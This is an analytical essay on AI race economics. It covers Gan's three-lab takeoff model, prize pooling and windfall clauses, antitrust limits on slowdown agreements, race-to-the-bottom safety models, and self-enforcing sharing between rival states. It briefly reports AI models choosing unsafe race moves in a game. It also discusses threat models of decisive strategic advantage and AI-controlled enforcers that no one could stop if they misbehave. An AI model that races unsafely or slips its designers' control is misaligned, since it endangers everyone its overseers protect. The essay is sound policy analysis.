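Most patent-race models leave out the possibility that the winner's invention will harm everyone. Gan includes it in his model of three AI labs. The race takes place during what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. It devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value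 of all three.

Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. It also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab that arrives a year before a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning.

Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce danger before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of each month's risk. In a race among three labs, a lab accepts the delay only if it cuts this total by 8.3 percentage points. Ordinary impatience for profits accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the prize. If one rule set the pace for all three labs, a cut of 0.25 points would justify the month.

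Gan's equations show the effect a sharing agreement would have, though he does not model one. In his main case, the prize is three times what each lab will be worth without it. Suppose each lab is worth $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, and the winner gets another $300 billion. If they pool half the prize and divide it equally, each is sure of $150 billion and they compete for the other $150 billion.

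In general, if p is a lab's chance of winning, pooling a fraction s of the prize changes its payoff in billions from

100 + 300p

to

100 + 100s + 300(1 − s)p.

With s at one half, each extra point of p is worth half as much as before, but a lab with an even one-in-three chance still expects $200 billion. This affects a lab's choice of speed in the same way as halving the advantage of arriving early, which Gan calls a contest "half as decisive". The reduction in hazard that a lab requires falls from 8.3 points to 4.5. Another of Gan's cases is an even closer match, because the prize equals what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and here both amounts are $150 billion. His case and this one give the same pace and risk.

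Pooling the whole prize makes p irrelevant, so the result is the same as Gan's case without a contest. The table lists these results alongside his figures for a common rule.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race with no sharing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Half the prize pooled | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
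| Whole prize pooled | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Pooling half the prize would reduce risk almost as much as the best rule that delays the labs by no more than a year. Pooling all of it would reduce risk by 63 percentage points, compared with 69 for a common rule with no limit on delay. The 6-point gap would remain because each lab would still ignore the danger it creates for the other two.

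Gan also tries the reverse, making each lab count all the danger from its own research while it still competes for the prize. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 33%. Sharing the whole prize therefore lowers the risk more, at least when racing carries a chance of catastrophe as high as 75%. If racing carries only a 25% chance, making labs count all the danger works better, although sharing the whole prize would still cut the chance to about 10%.

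### How far to trust these numbers

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He sets the effectiveness of safety research using the example's assumption that strict safety reviews would reduce the risk to 40%. He also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, that the prize makes up half the industry's final value, and that computing power doubles every six months. He did not estimate any of these inputs from data on real labs.

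Most importantly, he chose the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the speed he had assumed, so the model cannot be used to test whether real labs are racing for a prize. If they hurry for other reasons, such as fear of China or the founders' ambition, sharing the prize would slow them less. The calibration also fails if the period would last less than about 13 months at full speed or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%.

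The longest delays in the table are hard to take literally. A lab that spent 0.06% of its computing power on capability research would have nearly stopped doing it. In the model, the lab still finishes within six years because its supply of chips keeps growing exponentially. Gan also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race, which would give them another reason to keep improving their models. The result for pooling half the prize involves a much less extreme change, so it is probably a better guide.

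One lab could not achieve much by slowing down alone. Gan finds that if one of the three labs slowed to the pace of the common rule, the others would reduce their research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. A single lab's promise to share its winnings would probably also have little effect, since its rivals would still be racing for a prize they would not have to share.

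Labs would race less if there were fewer of them. With two labs, each spends 11% of its computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53%, whereas with four, they race as fast as they can and the chance is 81%. But each lab has the same computing power in both cases. If two labs merged and combined their chips, they might move faster than either had before.

Gan's most surprising result depends on a similar assumption. He finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their discoveries immediately, because nobody could get ahead and speed would bring no reward. However, in his equations three labs that share everything advance no faster than one lab working alone with the same effort. This leaves out the savings from ending duplicated work, which were the main benefit at SEMATECH. Gan acknowledges that real publication comes with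 delays, that labs would keep some findings private, and that foreign rivals could read the rest.

### The White House accord

American labs have already signed one joint agreement, though it doesn't cover how fast they develop AI or how they would split the prize. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent committee of its board oversee the results.

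The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said it was only a start. The text leaves open the possibility of making the promises law.

In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. The accord might still make the race safer by getting labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would also raise the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

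The labs could in principle add a profit-sharing clause. The accord gives them a reason to meet regularly, and no lab is far enough ahead to be sure it would lose by sharing. But under American law, such a clause would be riskier than anything they have signed so far.

### The antitrust obstacle

Pooling slows a race by reducing competition, and antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to compete less. In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled against two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, that had fixed their prices and pooled their profits. It objected to the pooling partly because papers that split their profits by a fixed formula have less reason to compete for readers and advertisers. The following year, Congress passed an exemption for such newspaper agreements.

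Even talking publicly about a slowdown has led to a lawsuit. On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They want to represent subscribers across the country, and argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that will reduce the value of their subscriptions.

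The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several labs described strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs accept that any company may choose to slow down on its own but object to the companies agreeing to do so. In Gan's model, restraint by one lab leaves a 57% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule, which corresponds to such an agreement, leaves a 6% chance.

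Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, replied that the companies could begin without one (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking for an exemption, and some senators have already tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

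The Trump administration has criticized AI companies for asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. It called the request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to protect their own position against newcomers, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether companies that asked for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

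The suspicion is reasonable because labs that agreed to slow down would also save money and face less pressure to cut prices, so a group that cared nothing about safety might ask for the same exemption. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered whether agreements to slow AI need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what the law already allows. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards.

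Another doubted that the law lets courts weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. A professional society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would be dangerous, and the Court rejected this defence. Labs that pooled their profits to prevent a catastrophe would make a similar argument, but about a much greater danger.

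Joint safety research is easier to defend under antitrust law. A federal law on cooperative research requires courts to weigh the benefits of qualifying joint ventures against their harms, instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes several ways labs could cooperate, from testing each other's models to pausing when a system crosses a danger threshold. He argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter labs from cooperating even where the fear is unfounded. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill meant to remove this deterrent for legitimate work on security risks. Such a bill would not necessarily protect an agreement to divide profits.

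The government could avoid the problem by taxing very large AI profits, since a tax requires no agreement between competitors. In Gan's model, a tax that took half the prize out of the industry would slow the labs less than pooling the same amount. The labs would accept a month of delay only if it cut cumulative hazard by 5.8 points, compared with 4.5 under pooling, because they would have less to lose in a catastrophe. Returning the money to the labs in equal parts would have the same effect as pooling, but voters might object to giving the revenue from a windfall tax back to AI companies.

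## How prize sharing affects safety and whether a leader would still sign

Labs can also get ahead by doing less safety work, but Gan's main results leave out this choice. If we let rivals choose how careful to be, we can work out whether sharing the prize makes them more careful, and whether a rival that learns it is ahead would still want to share.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e ranges from 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins to 1 for a team that thinks a rival's victory is as bad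 as disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader has 1.5 and the follower 1.3, so the gap D is 0.2, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety of 0.6, the follower could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. That would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The leader therefore has to lower its safety until the follower gains nothing by overtaking. This happens at 0.4, where the follower gets 0.2 either way, and the chance of disaster is then 60%.

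In general, the follower compares s − D with (1 − e)s, which are equal when s = D/e. A leader whose gap is at least e can be completely safe, while one that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. Anything that makes losing less painful lowers e and so makes the leader safer. If e were 0.25 in this example, the leader would choose a safety of 0.8.

### Why knowing the ranking can be dangerous

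Armstrong and his co-authors assume that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. The table uses their formulas with a maximum capability of 2 and an e of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% |

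Two teams that know nothing about who is ahead have equal chances of winning. If one cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. Winning is worth at most 0.5 more than losing, so the expected gain is at most a quarter of a point. But the team has an even chance of winning, and if it wins, the cut makes its AI a percentage point more likely to fail. That is an expected loss of half a point, which outweighs the gain, so the team doesn't make the cut. Once the teams know they are close, the same small cut could decide the race.

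News can do harm here by changing how carefully people work, rather than by preventing insurance as in the Hirshleifer effect. But it can also make disaster less likely. With a maximum capability of 1 and an e of 0.3, the chance of disaster falls from 49% when teams know only their own capability to 27% when they know everyone's.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two are more likely to be close together. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, likewise find that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

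In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where this e is the mathematical constant 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

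In the model, races are usually more dangerous when m is higher. When capabilities are public knowledge, states that are far apart in capability compete less, but states that are close cut more corners. In the main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if m is above about 6. Below that, a state gains so little from cutting corners that even close rivals remain fairly careful.

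Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while it had 40 itself. Better information might have prevented that race. But when the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that its satellite programme was behind, it sped up. The examples were chosen to explain the model, so they aren't much of a test of it.

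The value of openness may also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their main results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the Americans pressed ahead despite safety worries. If AI follows the same pattern, publishing capabilities would become more dangerous as the race went on.

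All these results assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's tests are dangerous too. Each side then takes less care, because its own caution does less to prevent a disaster.

### Promising the prize away

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Paolo Bova, Jonas Müller and Benjamin Harack (2021), adds a promise to share to the model of Armstrong and his co-authors. The winner gives a fraction t of the prize to good causes. Firms may value these donations less than money of their own, and g measures how much less. If g is 0, a donation is as good as keeping the money, and if g is 1, it is as bad as a disaster. If no disaster happens, the payoffs are:

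Winner: 1 − tg

Loser: 1 − e(1 − t) − tg

The difference between winning and losing falls from e to e(1 − t), and the leader's safety rises from D/e to

D(1 − tg) / (e(1 − t))

up to a maximum of 1. In the earlier example, D was 0.2 and e was 0.5. If the firms pledge half the prize and g is 0.2, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.47, so both gain.

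Bova and his co-authors call a clause early if firms sign it before they know their capabilities. It takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm risks being the only one to give money away. Their main example has two firms, a maximum capability of 2 and an e of 0.5. Without a clause, the firms later learn each other's capabilities and race with a 23% chance of disaster, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.58. If they pledge the whole prize, neither gains by winning, so the race is completely safe and each gets 1 − g. They therefore prefer a full pledge as long as g is at most about 0.4.

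Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous. With five firms, a full pledge is attractive up to a g of 0.67. That limit is higher than e, which is 0.5, so the firms would sign even if they liked the chosen causes less than a rival's victory.

An early sharing agreement would pay the rival instead of a charity, but the same model applies. Suppose two firms divide the whole prize equally and value each share in proportion to its size. Each then gets 0.75, halfway between the value of winning and the value of losing. This is equivalent to a g of 0.25, so both would sign. An equal split passes this test for any number of firms and any e, because each firm gets what it would get on average from a race with no danger.

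### Whether the leader would stay

A late clause is one that firms consider after they know who is ahead. A leader that is only slightly ahead still has good reason to sign. If its safety would otherwise be 0.4, its expected payoff would also be 0.4. With a g of 0.25, pledging two thirds of the prize would let it be completely safe and raise its payoff to 0.83. Bova and colleagues conclude that firms often have more reason to join late than early, and that early signers would rarely want to leave.

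The paper's own example does not support this conclusion. A leader whose gap is at least e is already completely safe, so no clause benefits it, and any clause with g above zero leaves it worse off. With an e of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the gap is at least e in (1 − 0.25)², or 56%, of random draws.

The paper misses this because of how it averages. For a leader whose safety would otherwise be s, it calculates the highest acceptable g as 1/(1 + s). This gives 0.5 for a completely safe leader, although such a leader would not willingly pledge anything to causes it valued less than its own profits. With these cases counted as 0.5, the average limit is 0.59 for a late clause and 0.42 for an early one. If we count them as zero, the late average falls to 0.31, and the early clause is easier to agree on.

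The next table shows what happens if firms pledge the whole prize early but the leader can cancel the clause once it knows the gap. These figures are calculated from the paper's equations.

| How bad giving seems (g) | Payoff to each firm if the clause holds | How often the leader would cancel | Chance of disaster if it can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 60% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 (same as an equal split) | 0.75 | 66% | 1.2% |
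| 0.40 | 0.60 | 72% | 3.3% |

So the leader would usually cancel, but the chance of disaster would still be far below the 23% of a race without a clause, because the leaders that cancel are mostly those far enough ahead to be careful anyway. The loser would get nothing in most races, so the clause fails as insurance, but it still makes races safer when the rivals are close.

Prize sharing's effect on safety depends on the follower believing that a leader who stays in the agreement will pay after winning. A follower that expects the leader to keep everything has as much reason to cut corners as before. Bova and his co-authors recognise that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

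However, real leaders would probably want to leave less than 56% of the time. In this model, a leader with a large gap is certain to win. A leader that could still lose through bad luck would have some use for insurance.

### How people act when they fall behind

The models assume that teams calculate the best response to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They paired online participants, who played companies in a race. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or Unsafe and move one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

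Choosing Unsafe also earned more in each round, but a winner who had always chosen it had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk of losing everything | How often players chose Unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
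| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices. The opponent's last move did predict them. In one version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

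The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant, and not significant at all when the analysis left out players' first moves. It also disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. Careful players also tend to fall behind because they are careful, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

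Also, a lost prize in the experiment hurt only the winner, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both sides. The experiment did not vary how much of the prize the winner kept, so it does not show whether sharing would make people more careful. It does suggest that one rival's recklessness makes the other more reckless, so a deal that made one side safer might make the other safer too.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. In the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% (GPT-5-nano) and 83% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time on average, compared with 56% for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But if the instructions described its company's executive as a risk-taker, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Because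 the results are this sensitive to wording, AI players are a poor guide to how governments or labs would behave.

### When the leader wants a pause

In the race-or-pause model by Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for losing safely if the winner takes everything, and −C for a catastrophe. The greater the uncertainty about the technology, σ, the more the result depends on luck. If two states are evenly matched and only one races, the racing state wins 82% of the time when σ is 0.1 and 68% when σ is 0.2.

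The table shows how large C must be before evenly matched states prefer to pause. The rows with sharing use an adapted model in which the states pool half the prize and divide that half equally.

| Uncertainty and sharing | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1, no sharing | 1.59 | 8.9 |
| σ = 0.1, half the prize pooled | 0.54 | 4.2 |
| σ = 0.2, no sharing | 0.76 | 2.2 |
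| σ = 0.2, half the prize pooled | 0.13 | 0.8 |

Between the two thresholds, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. Sharing lowers both thresholds, as uncertainty does. If the states pooled the whole prize, each would prefer to pause whatever its rival did, even if a catastrophe were no worse than losing everything.

Roussel and his co-authors describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. In their equations, however, one state always wins unless there is a catastrophe, and σ affects only each state's odds of winning. σ is the inverse of Emery-Xu's m, so a σ of 0.1 is the same as an m of 10. The two papers therefore find much the same thing, that rivals are more careful when a small advantage is less likely to decide the race.

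If one state is ahead, the follower is the main obstacle to a pause. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.2 higher and σ is 0.1. The leader will pause even if the follower races, as long as C is at least 1.35, but the follower will race against a paused leader unless C is at least 3.56. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a race between two firms. The leading firm advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and then waits for the research or its rival to catch up, while the follower always races.

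Gan cites work by Fudenberg and Koh, which found that two firms in this position have more difficulty sustaining a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. So although ignorance about capabilities makes the race safer in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, that may not hold for rivals who are trying to slow down together.

Sharing can also get the follower to pause. In the example with a leader 0.2 ahead, if C is 2 and there is no sharing, the leader pauses and the follower races, with expected payoffs of 0.51 for the leader and 0.21 for the follower. If they pool half the prize, the follower prefers to pause too, and the payoffs rise to 0.69 and 0.31. This leader would sign even though it knows it is ahead, because a reckless follower could still beat it or cause a catastrophe. But the follower will pause only if it expects the leader to share as agreed.

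## How much sharing can hold without an outside enforcer

No court can make a great power hand over half its gains from AI, so its rival has to judge whether that power will still want to share once it is ahead. Economists call this limited commitment, meaning that no outsider enforces the deal and each party keeps to it only while doing so leaves it better off. Much of what they know about it comes from studying workers and their employers, and farmers who help each other after bad harvests.

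### Why someone who is ahead would pay

Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied a firm and a worker who can each walk away whenever the market wage is better for them. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without Commitment*, asked how well two self-interested households could insure each other without formally enforceable contracts. In both cases, whoever is doing well pays only if they value the help they can expect later more than what they give up today.

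Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, worked out exactly when two people can share fully on these terms. Each has a random income every year and can see the other's. As in Denderski and Stoltenberg's model, anyone who fails to pay must live on their own income from then on. No punishment could be harsher, because anyone can always choose to live on their own income. Equal sharing lasts if someone who has just had the best possible year would still rather share for good than keep all of that year's income and live on their own income afterwards.

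Suppose the two people in Moorhouse's mild contest, where one gets 100 units and the other 25, repeat it every year with a fresh coin toss. With square-root utility, the winner has a utility of 10 if they keep all 100 units and 7.91 if they share equally, so sharing lowers their utility by 2.09 this year. In each later year, sharing gives them a utility of 7.91, compared with an average of 7.5 without sharing, a gain of 0.41.

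Whether those gains outweigh what the winner gives up by sharing depends on the discount factor, which measures patience. With a discount factor of 0.9, utility next year counts for 90% as much as utility today, and utility in two years counts for 81%. All the future gains are then worth 3.65 today, and the winner shares. At 0.8 they are worth only 1.62, and the winner leaves the agreement. Sharing lasts if the discount factor is at least about 0.84. These numbers come from applying Kocherlakota's condition to Moorhouse's example. Neither Kocherlakota nor Moorhouse calculated them.

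Kocherlakota found that sharing is easier to sustain among people who are more patient or more risk-averse. A worse outcome for the loser also helps, because today's winner has more to fear from losing next time. If the winner got all 125 units each year and the loser nothing, a discount factor of 0.59 would be enough.

### What happens when the lead lasts

Whoever leads an AI race this year will probably lead next year too, so a fresh coin toss every year describes the race poorly. The next table keeps the same incomes and utility, sets the discount factor at 0.95, and changes only how long a lead tends to last. It shows the most the leader would willingly pay each year, up to the 37.5 units that make the shares equal. These figures are also new calculations.

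| Chance that today's leader also leads next year | Average length of a lead | Most the leader would pay each year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 years | 37.5 |
| 80% | 5 years | 37.5 |
| 86% | 7 years | 37.5 |
| 90% | 10 years | 26 |
| 93% | 14 years | 12 |
| 95% | 20 years | 0 |
| 100% | permanent | 0 |

Equal sharing fails once the leader has more than about an 86% chance of leading again, and above about 95% the leader will share nothing. Greater patience raises these limits. With a discount factor of 0.99, equal sharing holds up to about 97%. But no amount of patience helps if the lead is permanent, because the leader will never need the other side's help and loses nothing by leaving the agreement.

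Research on politics supports the same conclusion. *Power fluctuations and political economy* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2011) models groups that take turns in power, with the group in power allocating the country's resources. In the model, a wider range of efficient compromises can last when power changes hands more often. This contradicts the common view that a stable ruling group does less damage to the economy.

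The stakes in an AI race are much larger than 100 against 25, which makes a leader more willing to share. Suppose the leader got 10,000 units every year and the other side got 1, with logarithmic utility as in Moorhouse's main example. With a discount factor of 0.95, the leader would share equally as long as it had at least about a 0.5% chance each year of losing its place. So if the parties are this cautious, the deal could hold even if leads lasted 200 years on average, and the danger comes from a lead that can never be reversed.

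Companies have lost first place in AI within months, well inside any of these limits. But a decisive strategic advantage is supposed to be a lead that rivals cannot overtake. A leader might also find another way to protect itself. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, point out that access to suitable savings could destroy an arrangement like this, because someone who can save for bad years does not need their neighbours' help.

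### Smaller payments, and a test in three villages

A smaller payment may hold even when equal sharing would not. In the coin-toss example with a discount factor of 0.8, the winner would refuse to pay 37.5 units but would pay 28. The winner would then keep about 72 units, and the loser would have 53 instead of 25.

Thomas and Worrall found that under the best contract of this kind, the parties keep the old terms for as long as both are willing to stay. When one is tempted to leave, the terms shift in its favour by just enough to keep it in. This adjustment is part of the original plan, unlike a leader's later demand to rewrite the deal. *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996) showed that the parties end up sharing fully in the long run if and only if they are patient enough.

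Ligon and colleagues describe two households that each have a 10% chance of losing half their income in any year. If their discount factor is above 0.965, they end up sharing fully, and if it is below 0.855, they don't share at all. In between, the arrangement resembles a loan. A household that has a bad year gets help, though less than full sharing would give it, and then pays some back each year until either household has another bad year. If the same household has the next bad year too, it gets the same help as before, however much it has already received.

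The model was tested on three farming villages in southern India, using six years of data on 34 households in one village and 36 in each of the others. The main question was how much a household's share of village consumption changed when its share of village income changed. The answer would be 0% with full insurance and 100% with none.

| Village | Actual response | Response the model predicts |
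|---|---|---|
| Aurepalle | 28% | 12.5% |
| Shirapur | 12% | 12.5% |
| Kanzara | 13% | 13% |

The households clearly insured each other, though only partly. The model fits two villages very well but predicts less than half the actual response in Aurepalle. In a further check on all three villages, the model's errors had almost no relation to household income, so the model seems to explain most of what the assumption of full insurance could not.

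The model is less good at explaining how much each household consumes. The version used for the table, which was fitted to changes in consumption, predicts more inequality than the villages had. Ligon and colleagues also fitted the model to levels of consumption. The predictions of this second version had correlations of 0.73, 0.61 and 0.76 with actual consumption in the three villages, compared with 0.60, 0.57 and 0.69 for full insurance. But it also predicts that consumption hardly responds to income, so neither version explains both the levels of consumption and the changes.

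The villages are encouraging evidence that people can share risk without courts, but they had two advantages over AI rivals. Ligon and colleagues treat each year's income as independent of the last, so their test does not cover lasting leads. Villagers can also shame or punish a neighbour who refuses to help. In the version of the model fitted to levels, the estimated penalties are equivalent to losing between 12% and 21% of consumption every year, and nobody could impose such penalties on a country with a decisive advantage.

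### Growing in step

A deal between AI rivals must therefore either prevent a permanent lead or bind the eventual leader before it gains that lead. Moorhouse discusses both approaches in the Forethought paper. In the first, the two countries grow in proportion, roughly keeping the balance they started with. If one grew too fast or tried to take more than its share, the other would retaliate, so cheating would bring a small gain now and a loss later.

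Each side would have to watch the other for violations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with satellites and inspections under their nuclear arms treaties. No side could gain so much from one violation that retaliation would come too late. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences, which kept both countries vulnerable and made an attack less attractive. AI rivals might similarly agree that each will keep some way of disabling the other's systems. A side would then need a much larger lead before it could safely break the agreement.

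Moorhouse worries that a country could secretly build the technology it needed to break away. A small hidden violation would then become a permanent lead, and the threat of retaliation would stop working just when the other side needed it. Growing in step also requires the leading country to hold back, which it will resist more the further ahead it is.

### AI systems that bind their owners

Countries might instead use AI to make promises they could not later break. Moorhouse suggests that each side could hand some decisions to AI systems that would retaliate against a violation even if retaliation no longer served any purpose. The idea resembles the "Dead Hand" mechanism of nuclear deterrence, except that an AI system could match its response to the size of the violation. A country that wanted to bind itself could also give an AI system the power to damage the country if its government broke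 the deal.

In Moorhouse's main example, the winner keeps 5,000 of its 10,000 units if it shares equally, so the system would have to be able to destroy at least half of everything the winner owned to make cheating pointless. A government would be reluctant to install such a system, because a malfunction or false alarm could ruin the country.

Binding only one side might be enough, as long as the lead can still change hands. Kocherlakota notes that when one party can commit, fixed shares can last if the other party's share is large enough. In the coin-toss example with a discount factor of 0.8, equal sharing fails when neither party can commit. If one can, a permanent split of 64 units for the party that hasn't committed and 61 for the one that has would hold, and both would prefer it to not sharing. If the lead is permanent, however, the winner has to be the one bound, and nobody knows beforehand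 who will win.

The other country would need to inspect the system and confirm that it worked as its owner described, which Moorhouse thinks could be difficult. A hidden off switch would make the promise worthless, and a country that had hidden one would have a strong reason to sign.

### A jointly built enforcer

The two countries could also build an enforcer together, such as an AI-controlled military force strong enough to punish whichever country broke the deal. In the past, rivals would have fought to control any force that powerful. Moorhouse thinks AI could reduce this problem because both sides could help design the system, check its motives, and perhaps make it impossible to tamper with.

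Both countries would need to see enough of the design to rule out a back door. They would also have to keep checking that the force was stronger than either of them, since a country that grew quickly could overtake it. If the AI behaved in ways its designers had not intended, neither country would be able to stop it. Designing the enforcer jointly addresses the fear that one side will take it over, but does less to protect against a mistake that both sides have made.

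A more gradual option is to merge functions that both countries perform, so that each depends on the other. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currency, partly to make war between them less likely. Moorhouse also mentions a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for major powers to develop frontier AI jointly. A country that could not run its AI without its partner would have a reason to keep sharing the benefits, but only until it learned to run the AI alone.

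Moorhouse is unsure whether any of this would work, though he is "more hopeful than not". He adds that countries could combine several of these devices, and that leaders might reject even a sound one because it seemed too strange or had never been tested.

### Chips that enforce a treaty

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, describe a more specific technology in which each AI chip would carry a small security processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove what the chip had been used for, or block computations that a treaty prohibited.

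This allows two kinds of treaty. Under the first, the chips only show whether each country is following the rules, and the other countries retaliate against any that isn't. Under the second, the chips enforce the rules themselves, and all or most of the member states must sign any update to those rules. Countries could also hold a mutual veto, with each bloc able to switch off much of the other's AI computing power. Aarne and Petrie do not expect countries to use this veto often, but it would be meant to give those behind some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

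The chips could also be used to share AI models. A leader could place a finished model on another country's protected chips so that the leader could not take it back and the other country could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The recipient would then have the model itself instead of a promise. But the leader would still have to share its next model, and Aarne and Petrie think countries would probably have to enforce that by other means.

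They use a simple model to test whether countries would stay in such a treaty. The treaty is worth 1 to each country, winning the race is worth U, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If breaking the treaty gives a country a chance W of winning, and the race carries a risk R of catastrophe, the country stays as long as

U × (1 − R) × W < 1

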